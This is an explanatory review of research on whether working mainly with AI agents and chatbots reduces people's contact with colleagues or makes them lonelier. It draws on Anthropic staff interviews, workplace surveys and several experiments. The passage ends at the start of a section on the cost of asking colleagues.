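# Working mainly with AI instead of people: the evidence on human contact, loneliness and withdrawal

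## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as writing and testing code, while a person directs and checks it. Some people now spend much of the working day with such agents or with chatbots, and researchers have begun to study how this affects their dealings with other people.

Programmers are the clearest example. A programmer might start several agents on separate jobs, then move among them, reading what each has produced and sending it back with corrections. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, describes this as a move from pairing with one AI to managing a team of them. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical at first because one person can review only so much code, but in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025) he reports taking up the habit. A programmer who comes across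 a confusing piece of code might also now ask an agent about it, rather than finding out who wrote it and asking them, as they would have done a few years ago.

On at least one team, asking AI before a colleague is the agreed practice. Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, describes the team that builds Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Engineers there used to look for the author of the code, and now they ask Claude first. Claude has helped with every change to the code, so knowing who made a change no longer answers the question. Anthropic (2025) reported the same habit among its engineers more widely. Fung's team keeps human reviewers for legal risk, security and product judgement, but many small questions now go to Claude.

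Few people work mainly with AI yet. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, found that 16% used AI daily in their work as of August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week. The daily share was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in other industries. Daily use can mean a single query, so the share who work mainly with AI must be smaller. But the use of AI agents is growing fast. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a survey in which 59% of respondents used agents at work at least occasionally, up from 31% a year earlier. Of those who ran several specialised agents, 85% did so every day.

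The common worry is that people who talk to machines all day will stop talking to each other. It contains three separate claims:

- **AI use reduces human contact**, meaning the number of people someone deals with and the time spent with them. To test this, researchers have to count conversations, messages or hours, with AI and without it.
- **AI use increases loneliness**, the feeling of having less or poorer connection than one wants. Counting cannot settle this. Researchers have to ask people how they feel.
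- **AI use leads some people into harmful withdrawal**, in which they drop friends, family or work to their own cost.

Averages are nearly useless for testing the claim about withdrawal. Suppose that one user in a thousand withdrew so badly that their loneliness score rose by three standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, is roughly how far a typical score lies from the group's average). The average across all users would rise by only 0.003 SD, far too little for a trial of several hundred people to detect. Individual cases can show that such withdrawal happens, but not how common it is, and they rarely show whether AI caused it.

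### Contact, loneliness and support

The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction between behaviour and feeling. It defines loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the connections people want and those they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections. *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support* adds a distinction between the structure of someone's network (how many contacts they have, and how often) and its function, which is social support (the advice, practical help and comfort that other people provide).

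Contact, loneliness and support do not always go together. Suppose a programmer used to speak to ten people a day, most of whom were interrupting, and speaks to two now that the team uses AI agents. The programmer has a happy home life and two old friends who would help in any emergency, so contact has fallen a lot while loneliness and support have not changed. A colleague on the same team sits in meetings with eight people every day but is lonely and would not ask any of them for a favour.

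Measurements support this. The psychologist Matthias Mehl developed a smartphone app that records 30 seconds of sound every 12 minutes, with participants' permission, so that researchers can estimate how much of the day people spend alone. The University of Arizona's *Researchers examine the relationship between loneliness and being alone* describes a study in which participants were alone for 66% of their time, and being alone and feeling lonely overlapped by only 3%. However, those who were alone for more than three-quarters of the time felt the loneliest, so extreme cases may differ.

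Peng and Roth (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, found a similar result with a different method. They prompted 272 adults in Indiana, all aged 55 or over, four times a day for a week to report whom they were with and what they were doing. Loneliness was not significantly related to the share of moments spent alone or the number of people they were interacting with. But people whose interactions were one SD closer and warmer scored 0.24 SD lower on loneliness, and people with more stressful interactions scored higher. Only 40% of the sample had jobs, so the result may not apply to a software team.

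Contact is still related to loneliness, though. In a diary study described in the University of Reading's *How solitude boosts wellbeing*, people reported feeling lonelier on days when they spent more hours alone. A person's loneliness can therefore vary with contact from day to day, even if people with little contact are, on the whole, scarcely lonelier than others. A study that finds less contact among AI users would still need to measure the effect on loneliness separately.

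### How researchers measure them

Loneliness is usually measured with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, and *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* divides the loneliness it measures into intimate, relational and collective kinds, which roughly mean lacking someone close, people to talk to, and a group to belong to. Many studies use a three-question version instead. Peng and Roth, for instance, asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated from others, with answers from "hardly ever" to "often". A total score doesn't show which kind of loneliness has changed, which matters here because losing the chat around a work question would presumably affect the relational or collective kind before the intimate one. Answers can also be inaccurate because people find it hard to recall a span of weeks and their mood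 when answering affects what they report, according to *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices*.

Some researchers ask a single direct question, such as how much of the past few hours the person felt lonely. This is quick enough to repeat several times a day. But the answer depends on the word "lonely", which some people may be reluctant to apply to themselves, and there are no related questions to check the answer against.

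Diaries and repeated phone prompts record contact close to the time it happens, which avoids much of the memory problem. But they take effort, and people drop out or never start. Of the 509 people in the survey from which Peng and Roth drew their sample, 272 took part in the phone prompts, and they answered about three-quarters of the prompts. A prompt also records only the moment it arrives, so prompts will usually miss a two-minute exchange at a colleague's desk, which is the sort of contact most likely to disappear when people turn to an agent.

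Device logs don't rely on memory, but each device misses some human contact. A sound recorder would count a programmer as alone during an afternoon spent typing messages to colleagues. Records of chatbot use show how much someone used the AI, but not whom they met. Devices also fail. *Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device to Identify Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that a planned comparison of hours of detected speech with reported loneliness was abandoned because too little of the two kinds of data matched.

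Several studies measure social support with the Lubben Social Network Scale. According to *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection*, its six-item form combines network size, frequency of contact and perceived support. A change in the score could come from any of these.

### How AI use could change contact

Displacement means that AI use takes the place of contact with people. The simplest version of the argument is that time spent with a chatbot comes out of time with other people. Researchers made the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. One of them, Robert Kraut, also co-authored the 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT users were paid to stop using it.

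*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that experiment, describes another route, in which AI removes the reason to ask someone. An assistant is always available, and using it avoids the awkwardness of imposing on a colleague. A twenty-second question to an agent might replace a ten-minute conversation with a colleague, half of it small talk. If this is the main route, hours of AI use are a poor guide to how much contact someone has lost, and a study that compares heavy with light users could miss the effect.

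AI might also increase contact by freeing up time. Someone who finishes the day's work by four has time for friends, children or a longer lunch with the team. Zhao and colleagues describe this possibility alongside displacement. However, people may use the time to take on more work instead. Both effects can happen to the same person at once, so a study may find no overall change in contact because they cancel out, for example when someone asks colleagues fewer questions but spends more evenings with friends.

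How much a lost exchange matters depends on the value of contact with acquaintances. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are valuable because they move in different circles from us. Close friends tend to know the same people and things, so we more often hear news from acquaintances. In a company, such an acquaintance might be the engineer two teams away who wrote a puzzling piece of code and mentions in passing that the module is about to be removed.

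Granovetter's argument is about information. On feelings, Zhao and colleagues rely on the psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn, whose 2014 paper *Is Efficiency Overrated?* reported that even minimal social interactions improve people's mood and sense of belonging. Peng and Roth, whose results fit less well, measured how much people's interactions exposed them to new information and perspectives, the benefit weak ties are supposed to bring, and found no significant link with loneliness. Both findings may hold, because a short chat can improve someone's mood for an afternoon without changing how lonely they feel in general. In that case, a programmer who stops asking colleagues questions loses some knowledge and some pleasant moments but does not necessarily become lonely.

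### Using AI for work and using it for company

Much of the research on AI and loneliness is about companionship use, or turning to AI for company, emotional support or a relationship. The programmer's day consists of instrumental use, which means using AI for tasks such as writing, coding or finding information. Findings about companionship use may not apply to instrumental use.

Instrumental use of chatbots is far more common than use for emotional support or companionship. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them for tasks at work (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Only 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so that 4% is roughly one chatbot user in twelve. Among adults under 30,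 one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

The share is even smaller when counted by messages. In a 2025 OpenAI study, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These figures leave out apps built for companionship, such as Character.ai. OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates use for work.

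"Personal" use is a much wider category than companionship. Anthropic classes about 35% of conversations in its Claude chat and Cowork products as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, but people most often get an explanation or a recommendation from these conversations. The same person may also direct agents all day and talk to a chatbot about a divorce in the evening, and a study that records only total hours will mix the two kinds of use.

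### Cause and coincidence

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that few US adults think chatbots either help or hurt their relationships. But people can't observe the life they would have led without AI, so researchers compare AI users with other people, or with themselves at another time. These comparisons can mislead in two ways.

*Selection* means that heavy and light users already differed before they used AI, and that this earlier difference explains their different outcomes. For example, programmers who have always preferred to work alone may adopt agents sooner, and would have had fewer conversations than their colleagues even without agents.

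*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is really the cause. For example, someone who moves to a city where they know no one may talk to a chatbot every evening because they are lonely. A survey would record both heavy use and loneliness, even though the loneliness came first.

*Randomisation* guards against both, because chance decides who uses the AI. If a company tosses a coin for each of 400 programmers to decide who gets agents this spring, the solitary and the lonely will be split roughly equally between the two groups. Any difference in contact by summer that is too large to be luck must then come from having the agents.

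## What workers report: Anthropic's engineers and surveys of office staff

Anthropic's engineers began working mainly with AI earlier than most people. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how their work had changed, and interviewed 53 of them at length. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

The study's findings about colleagues all come from the interviews. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, covers tasks, time, output and how much work people could hand over to Claude, but not contact with colleagues or loneliness. The study can therefore show what kinds of change people noticed, but gives only a rough idea of how many people noticed them.

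A prominent theme of the interviews was that people now took questions to Claude first that they used to take to colleagues. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they relied on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still talked to people about it. Neither figure measures how far contact with colleagues fell. The first employee, for example, was also asking far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks sixty in total, with 85% going to Claude, they still ask colleagues nine.

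Several interviewees said mentoring had changed because Claude can do much of the coaching senior engineers used to do. One senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The engineer was therefore partly missing the pleasure of being useful.

About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team worked together. One still met with people, shared context and chose directions with them. AI sometimes brought people together, too. An engineer described how a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could shrink to a session of a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room to comment. Others had less contact with their colleagues and disagreed about whether this was bad. One was glad not to be taking up other people's time, while another disliked hearing "have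 you asked Claude?" so often.

The interviewees were not a random sample. About half of the survey responses came from people who answered a post on the company's messaging system. The rest came from the 31% who replied among 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The researchers then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. Anthropic acknowledges this probably favoured people with strong opinions about Claude. Respondents also gave their names, and Anthropic warns they may have exaggerated the benefits of its product. That makes their complaints more believable, because employees had little reason to invent drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the complaints were common. The study is also old for this field. At the time, Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, and engineers now hand over much longer jobs.

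### The Claude Code team in 2026

Fung's team has a rule to ask Claude before asking the author of the code. In June 2026, she said on Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *Building the most AI-pilled engineering team in the world*, that after a while the team "felt it could start being a lonely experience" because everyone was working with their agents so much. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), the news story that spread her remark, was stronger: *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*. Fung was describing a mood that the team had noticed in itself but had not measured.

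The podcast's host compared the new way of working to the parallel play of toddlers, who sit side by side while each builds with their own blocks. Fung agreed, according to 新智元's Chinese report on the interview, *Claude写80%代码，Anthropic工程师却越来越孤独* (2026).

Her team responded by arranging reasons to meet. It held hackathons, mainly so that people would interact as a team, and started lunches where engineers program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. 新智元 reports that team members also schedule their focus time together.

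Fung considered the hackathons and lunches a success because, she said, people learn a lot from watching each other work. That is a good result, but it is different from feeling less lonely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Rogelberg that pairing used to be about working through a hard problem together, and is now increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses the tools. This contact is easier to lose than the kind that came from having to find the person who wrote some code, because a busy engineer can skip the lunch and still finish the day's work.

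### Asking colleagues less

Surveys of office workers cover many more people than Anthropic's study, in much less detail. The most relevant comes from BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026, after surveying just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives the main figures:

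- 83% said that AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information.
- 37% said the same of a routine conversation or check-in.
- 20% said that they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues.
- 49% said that teammates come to them less often because those teammates go to AI first.

Many of the 83% may have lost very little contact, since people who wanted a quick fact could already use a search engine. The 20% figure is probably a better guide to how many have changed their habits.

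The 49% and the 20% could both be right, even though the 49% looks too high, because one person who stops asking questions can affect several colleagues. But the 49% combines something respondents could observe with an explanation they mostly had to guess. A worker can notice that a teammate has stopped dropping by without knowing whether the teammate turned to AI, started working from home, learned the job or moved to another project.

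Still, people do notice, and some mind. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who was interviewed for a separate *Harvard Business Review* article by the researcher Zach Mercurio. "No one really asks me anything anymore", the manager said, because they ask Microsoft's assistant Copilot instead. He sometimes wondered what the point of him was. Mercurio writes about feeling needed by others, which someone could lose without becoming lonely in the usual sense.

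In a global survey by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, 74% of regular AI users said they now ask a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Some 59% of workers asked colleagues for second opinions less often. According to *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*, a much larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, with about 48,000 respondents in 47 countries, found that half of employees use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues.

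These surveys make it likely that many workers now ask AI at least some questions they would once have asked a person, but they are poor evidence of how many. Someone who diverts one question a month can truthfully give the same answer as someone who diverts ten a day. The estimates also depend on memory, and people misjudge how AI has changed their work. In a study by the research nonprofit METR, cited by Anthropic, experienced developers overestimated how much AI had raised their productivity. Daniel Deceuster, a marketing director, estimates in an interview for *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (Ito, 2026) that he deals with colleagues about 50% less than before. He may be right, but checking would require experiments on help-seeking or records of emails and meetings.

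Workers' reasons for preferring AI fit the idea that it removes the need to ask someone. In Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, the most common reason for turning to AI rather than a colleague was that it is available around the clock (42%), followed by speed and quality (30%).

### Trust and connection within teams

Several surveys have asked whether heavy AI users get on worse with their teams. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that the more people turned to AI instead of a teammate, the less trust and coordination they reported. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, describes this as a drop of at least 20% that happens when people start asking AI instead of a colleague. The survey can't show such a drop, because it compared different people and didn't follow anyone as they started using AI this way. Someone who distrusts their teammates,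 or whose team is badly run, has a good reason to ask a chatbot instead.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reported a similar pattern among its employees in January 2026. According to Ito, the most active AI users trusted their teams less than intermittent users did. The suggested explanation is that they spent more time alone and less with colleagues. Cisco concluded that AI "can unintentionally create isolation" when people adopt it individually.

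Cisco has also published a broader and much more positive account of its research on staff, covering August 2024 to October 2025. Unlike most survey researchers, its analysts could combine employees' answers with logs of AI use, office attendance and promotions. They found that AI users were more engaged, stayed at the company longer and were promoted faster. These results are compatible with the finding on trust, since an ambitious employee may do well and still think little of the team. They also show that heavy users differ from their colleagues in many ways, any of which might affect trust.

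The consulting firm Deloitte found that 83% of high-trust teams used AI, against 63% of other teams. This seems to contradict Cisco's result, but Deloitte compared users with non-users, while Cisco compared its heaviest users with occasional ones. Both results could be true if high-trust teams take up AI more readily and the people who use it most then drift away from their teammates. Trust may also affect AI use more than AI use affects trust.

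The largest of the US surveys comes from ADP Research, part of a payroll company. Since October 2024 it has asked a panel of 2,500 US workers each month how often they use generative AI in their jobs, and it has analysed answers from more than 30,000 respondents. Hayes and Northup report in *AI isn't just changing work. It might be changing workers* that people who used AI almost every day were the most engaged and motivated, but also the least likely to feel strongly connected to their colleagues and employers. "Connection" here means feeling seen, heard and valued at work, so it doesn't measure how often people talk to colleagues or how lonely they are.

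Hayes and Northup suggest several explanations besides AI, including the kind of work people do. ADP Research's *Today at Work* (2025) shows that 47% of workers in technology services used AI daily and 7% never did. In hotels and restaurants, 10% used it daily and 33% never did. Suppose that 30% of technology workers and 50% of hotel and restaurant workers feel strongly connected, whether or not they use AI. In a sample with equal numbers from each industry, about a third of daily users would feel strongly connected, compared with nearly half of those who never use AI, even though AI had no effect on anyone.

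Sex could matter in the same way, since men under 40 were the heaviest users and men of all ages felt less connected than women regardless of AI use. Hayes and Northup do not report checking whether industry explained the result on connection. They did check this for another result, that daily users were more likely to be looking for a new job, and found the same pattern within technology and information companies.

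The results of ADP's later global survey were more positive. It covered over 39,000 workers in 36 markets, according to ADP's *Nearly half of UK workers now use AI at least weekly* (2026). Hayes and Northup, in *AI powers into the workplace*, found that frequent AI users were more likely to belong to a team and to think they were on the best one. Only 11% of daily users were overloaded by stress, compared with 23% of people who never used AI. The two surveys asked about different things, and people can think highly of a team while feeling that it pays them little attention. But ADP's data as a whole give little support to the idea that AI users are on bad terms with their colleagues.

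Gensler's 2026 Global Workplace Survey is even more favourable. According to Brafton, a marketing agency, it found that people who use AI regularly both at work and at home are less likely than late adopters to work alone, and more likely to collaborate and socialise with coworkers. This may also be a selection effect, if people who are quick to try new tools are more outgoing or have jobs with more meetings.

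### Loneliness at work

Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury surveyed 1,545 US knowledge workers, all regular AI users, to measure loneliness at work. They published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in mid-2026. According to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, 16% of respondents scored high on the loneliness scale, 36% medium and 48% low.

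Just over half of these AI users were at least moderately lonely at work. The survey included no non-users and had no measurements from before people started using AI, so the share might have been the same without it. In Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, Hadley says the data do not indicate that talking with AI makes people lonelier in general. The data don't suggest that it cures loneliness either, since only 12% said that using AI made them feel less lonely.

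Hadley and Wright also adapted a questionnaire about support from human colleagues to ask about AI. Some 74% of respondents used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support, far more than the 10% of US adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted as support. The most common kind in Hadley and Wright's survey was career advice, at 64%, which is hardly companionship. But half used AI for "friendship and enjoyment" and 35% for emotional support, so instrumental and companionship use overlap even among office workers.

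Hadley, who studies loneliness, still worries about the long run. She told Canadian HR Reporter that she no longer contacts many of the colleagues, experts and research assistants she would once have asked for help, because she doesn't need to. Anthropic's engineers described the same change.

Some surveys ask people whether AI has made them lonelier. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, found that 21% of Generation Z workers said they felt lonelier since AI tools arrived in their workplace. To answer accurately, people must remember how lonely they were a year or more ago. Much else may have happened since, and the question leads them to link any change to AI. Lonely people may be especially likely to make that link, since Hadley and Wright found that lonely employees were more pessimistic about AI and more likely to fear that it would worsen or take their jobs.

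In a survey of 1,000 US knowledge workers by Moo, a company that prints business cards, nearly 79% felt isolated at work, HR Dive reports. The figure was 84% among those whose employers urged them to use AI, which HR Dive treats as a possible link between AI and isolation. But it was 89% among Generation Z, so age could explain the whole difference if employers push AI hardest on younger staff.

### Remote work, layoffs and sponsors

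Remote work could also explain these results. People who can do their jobs with AI can often do them from home, and working from home reduces contact by itself. *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* describes a study of 61,182 Microsoft employees, published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When the pandemic sent staff home, the time they spent collaborating across groups fell by roughly 25%. The paper argues that AI is now making the same pattern worse, but a survey of AI users who mostly work from home would find weak ties to colleagues even if AI had no effect.

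Remote work is a less convincing explanation at Cisco, at least, because employees who chose to come into the office three or more days a week were more likely to use AI than those who came in less. If going to the office builds trust, AI users there should have trusted their teams more, yet the heaviest users trusted them less. But the attendance figures cover only whether people used AI at all, so the most active users might still have been at home.

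Job insecurity might also make people feel cut off from colleagues and employers. Rogelberg reports about 120,000 tech layoffs in the first half of 2026, and some of the companies cited AI. In ADP's US survey, 31% of daily AI users strongly agreed that they were scared AI would replace them. If AI damages working relationships by making people fear for their jobs or leaving them with fewer colleagues, lunches and hackathons are unlikely to repair much of it.

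Most of the companies behind these surveys sell something that the results help to promote. BetterUp, a coaching company, ends its page on an earlier survey with the same Stanford lab by advertising its own platform, which it says turns spending on AI into better performance. Gensler designs offices, and found that the keenest AI users are less likely than late adopters to work alone. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a company can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, and a coaching company has little reason to publicise a finding that teams are doing fine. Hadley and Wright's survey, by contrast, came from university researchers, and the lead researcher's interpretation is one of the most cautious.

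### When less contact is welcome

Some people think it would be an improvement if AI reduced contact at work. Office workers had complained for years that meetings and messages left them no time to work, and few of those exchanges meant much to anyone. Fung describes a weekly review on one of her former teams, at which everyone stared at a laptop, looked up to give a status report and looked down again. The team cancelled the meeting after she asked why they were holding it, though a researcher counting hours of human contact would have recorded this as a loss.

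Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) acknowledges the relief of solving a problem without waiting for someone or having to "bug" them. Peter Pang, a cofounder of the AI agent company Creao AI, told Ito that he used to spend 60% of his time managing employees and now spends about 10%, and that he gets on better with his engineers and cofounders because they argue less. Pang sells AI agents, though, and his engineers' own accounts would be useful.

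The main objection is that small exchanges often do more than answer the question. Smashing Magazine describes a two-minute exchange of messages that grows into twenty minutes at a whiteboard, and a quick question that reveals two people have misunderstood what they are building. People can't easily tell in advance which questions will lead to this, so they can't send only the dull ones to AI. Niederhoffer and colleagues, whom Werdmuller quotes, note that people also consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy the conversation. A worker who is relieved not to have to ask may therefore be giving up something they would have liked.

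For programmers, the argument from interruptions may also be getting weaker. Programmers traditionally needed two to four hours of unbroken concentration to get anything done, so a colleague's question could be very disruptive. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison says this has changed completely and interruptions are now much less disruptive. If so, the programmers who have most thoroughly replaced their colleagues with agents are also the ones whose work would suffer least from interruptions.

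How people use AI also matters. According to Ito, BetterUp found that people who use AI to help them deal with colleagues, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, have more interactions with them than they did a year earlier. Workers can also seek out company deliberately. Deceuster, a self-described extrovert, now walks over to colleagues' desks when he could send a message. But his colleagues are trying to work, and he worries about losing his job if people come to see him as a distraction.

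## Do people who use AI ask their colleagues less? Two sets of experiments

Experiments in which researchers decide who uses AI can come closer than surveys of office staff to settling whether AI changes how people treat their colleagues. Two groups have run such experiments, and their results seem to conflict. Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, reported that working with AI made people lonelier but led them to help colleagues more. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, reported that people who use AI for a task are less inclined to ask a colleague for help with it.

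### Four studies from before ChatGPT

Tang and colleagues collected their data in the springs of 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They started from the theory that people keep track of how much contact they have with others and try to get more when they have too little. An AI system that gives advice resembles a colleague, so people half expect its answers to come with a smile or sign of approval, and they don't get one. Tang and colleagues predicted that people would therefore want company more, and so help their colleagues more. They also predicted that people would feel lonelier, and so sleep worse and drink more after work.

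The first study was a survey of 166 engineers at a biomedical company in Taiwan, who used AI systems to design and test procedures and equipment. In the first week, the engineers reported how often they used AI. A week later, they reported how lonely they felt and how much they wanted company. In the third week, a coworker rated how much each engineer helped others, and a relative who lived with the engineer reported on their sleep and drinking. Engineers who used AI more were lonelier, and lonelier engineers slept worse and drank more. But AI may not be the cause, because the engineers who used it more may have differed in other ways, such as having jobs that involved little teamwork.

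The second study was a field experiment with 126 consultants at an Indonesian property company, 120 of whom completed it. Their AI systems matched customers with properties and estimated prices. For three working days, one randomly chosen group used AI as much as possible and the other did not use it. The AI group ended up 2.1 points lonelier, or about 1.2 standard deviations (SD).

In the third study, conducted online, 214 US workers advised an imaginary lemonade stand on its location, recipe and prices, either alone or with an AI adviser that spoke in a synthetic voice. Those with the adviser felt about 0.4 SD lonelier afterwards than those who worked alone. The fourth study repeated the three-day experiment with 294 employees of a Malaysian technology company, who used AI for work such as financial forecasting, budgeting and allocating resources. The AI group was about 0.5 SD lonelier.

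The table gives the correlation between AI use and each outcome. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Study | Loneliness | Insomnia | Drinking | Helping colleagues | Frequency of contact with coworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, survey | 0.24* | 0.20* | 0.19* | 0.10 | −0.03 |
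| Indonesia, three-day experiment | 0.64* | 0.38* | 0.32* | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| US, online simulation | 0.29* | −0.03 (expected) | −0.19* (intended) | −0.06 (intended) | not reported |
| Malaysia, three-day experiment | 0.23* | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Greater loneliness was the only outcome associated with AI use in all four studies. AI use was also associated with more insomnia and drinking in Taiwan and Indonesia, but in Malaysia the two groups slept and drank about the same, and in the US the AI group intended to drink less.

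### Did AI users really help more?

None of the four studies found a significant overall relationship between AI use and helping. The reported rise in helping is an *indirect effect*, the product of two linked estimates. In Malaysia, using AI raised people's wish for company by 1.47 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.10 points more helping, as rated by a coworker. The indirect effect was therefore a rise of about 0.15 points.

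But AI also raised loneliness by 0.70 points, and each point of loneliness went with 0.22 points less helping. This fall of about 0.15 points cancelled the rise in helping, so the AI users helped no more than the others did.

The results on sleep have a similar problem. Tang and colleagues found an indirect effect of AI on insomnia through loneliness in every study, including the two in which AI users slept, or expected to sleep, no worse overall. Random assignment supports only the claim that using AI affects loneliness. The claim that loneliness then affects sleep rests on comparing lonely people with less lonely people, and the lonely ones may sleep badly for other reasons, such as trouble at home.

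Two of the predicted links were each missing from one study. In Indonesia, lonelier consultants did not drink significantly more once the analysis accounted for which group they were in, so loneliness doesn't explain why the AI group drank more. The other prediction was that AI would raise loneliness more among people with high attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to worry about being abandoned. It did so in all three experiments. In Malaysia, for example, loneliness rose by 1.12 points among anxious employees and by a statistically insignificant 0.27 among the least anxious. The Taiwanese survey showed no such difference.

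### How far to trust the rise in loneliness

The Malaysian experiment is the most convincing of the four because its two groups had similar ages, attachment styles and attitudes to AI. In the US study, the published correlations imply that the AI group was seven or eight years older on average and much less inclined to keep others at a distance. Chance would very rarely produce gaps that large, so there was probably an error in either the assignment or the published figures. The Indonesian groups also differed in age and share of men, but by less.

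Even in Malaysia, employees knew which group they were in, so those asked about loneliness after three days of using AI "as much as possible" might have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also compared using AI heavily with giving it up, as in the later experiment that paid ChatGPT users to stop. The employees normally worked with AI, so three days without it also changed their routine. Three days was also too short to show whether the loneliness would have lasted.

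In all three workplace studies, people who used more AI reported dealing with their coworkers about as often as the others did (last column of the table). If that is right, they became lonelier without losing contact. The US study fits this, since both groups worked alone and differed only in whether they had an AI adviser. The theory also predicts this, because in it the disappointment comes from the exchange with the AI itself. However, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a lack of interaction with people.

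It's hard to know how much of this applies to AI today. Unlike a price estimator, a modern chatbot can hold a conversation, and it gives much more of the feedback that AI lacks according to the theory. That could make working with AI less lonely than it was in 2021. But a chatbot can also answer far more of the questions that people used to take to colleagues, so it could reduce contact in a way that the older systems did not.

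### Imagining a task with and without AI

Chow and colleagues studied those questions directly with a vignette experiment, in which participants read short descriptions of situations and report what they would do. 248 US knowledge workers each rated ten situations, two without AI and eight with it. The researchers removed a few answers given too fast, which left 2,444 ratings.

In every situation, the participant works at an imaginary company and has to finish part of a presentation that day. A colleague of similar standing, called Sam in the published examples, is working on another part. In one version, the task is to propose new products in response to recent industry trends. The participant either thinks up ideas alone or asks a general-purpose AI assistant on their own computer for some, then chooses which to develop and prepares the slides. The participant then gives three ratings from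 1 to 5, for whether they would value, seek and use Sam's feedback. The help-seeking score is the average of the three.

The researchers varied the task, the AI's share of the work, whether the AI could draw on company files, and whether colleagues could see the exchange. The same people rated situations with and without AI, so the difference in ratings can't be due to the kind of people who choose to use AI. For example, someone who never asks anyone for help would give low scores to both.

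Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower with AI, but the fall depended on the task:

| Task | Fall in help-seeking with AI (points on a five-point scale) | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming new products | 0.41 | Yes |
| Improving a draft | 0.26 | Yes |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view of a past project | 0.17 | No |
| Searching for competitors' products | 0.12 | No |

The two smaller falls may still be real, since each task had only about 120 ratings without AI, which makes modest differences hard to detect. The result for reassurance makes sense, though. One participant said that a colleague who had been through the same project could offer context and validation that AI couldn't fully replicate.

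The small fall for search is more surprising, since office workers in surveys most often mention quick information as something they now get from AI. But search had the lowest help-seeking score of any task, so there were few conversations for AI to replace. Participants saw little point in discussing facts with a colleague, or didn't want to bother anyone with something they could look up. The search task also involved public information, on which Sam had no special knowledge. We therefore can't infer much from this result about questions whose answers may not be written down anywhere, such as when a programmer asks the author of some code why it works as it does.

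The fall in asking colleagues was largest for brainstorming, although people often think of new ideas as a human strength. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from coworkers. Chow and colleagues also suggest that people find it hard to judge when they have enough good ideas. A polished list from an AI can look finished, so the worker stops before asking a colleague who might have added something to it.

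Participants who imagined the AI preparing their whole section did not detectably differ in their willingness to involve Sam from those who imagined taking a few suggestions from it. Perhaps people involve a colleague when they feel they still need help, and either kind of AI use can remove that feeling. If this result holds in real work, moving from chatbots to AI agents would not by itself make people ask colleagues less about a given task. But participants imagined making a single request to an AI, which is very different from directing several agents all day.

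Access to company files made no overall difference either, but most of the tasks did not depend on inside knowledge. Access might make a difference for tasks that do.

### What it costs to ask

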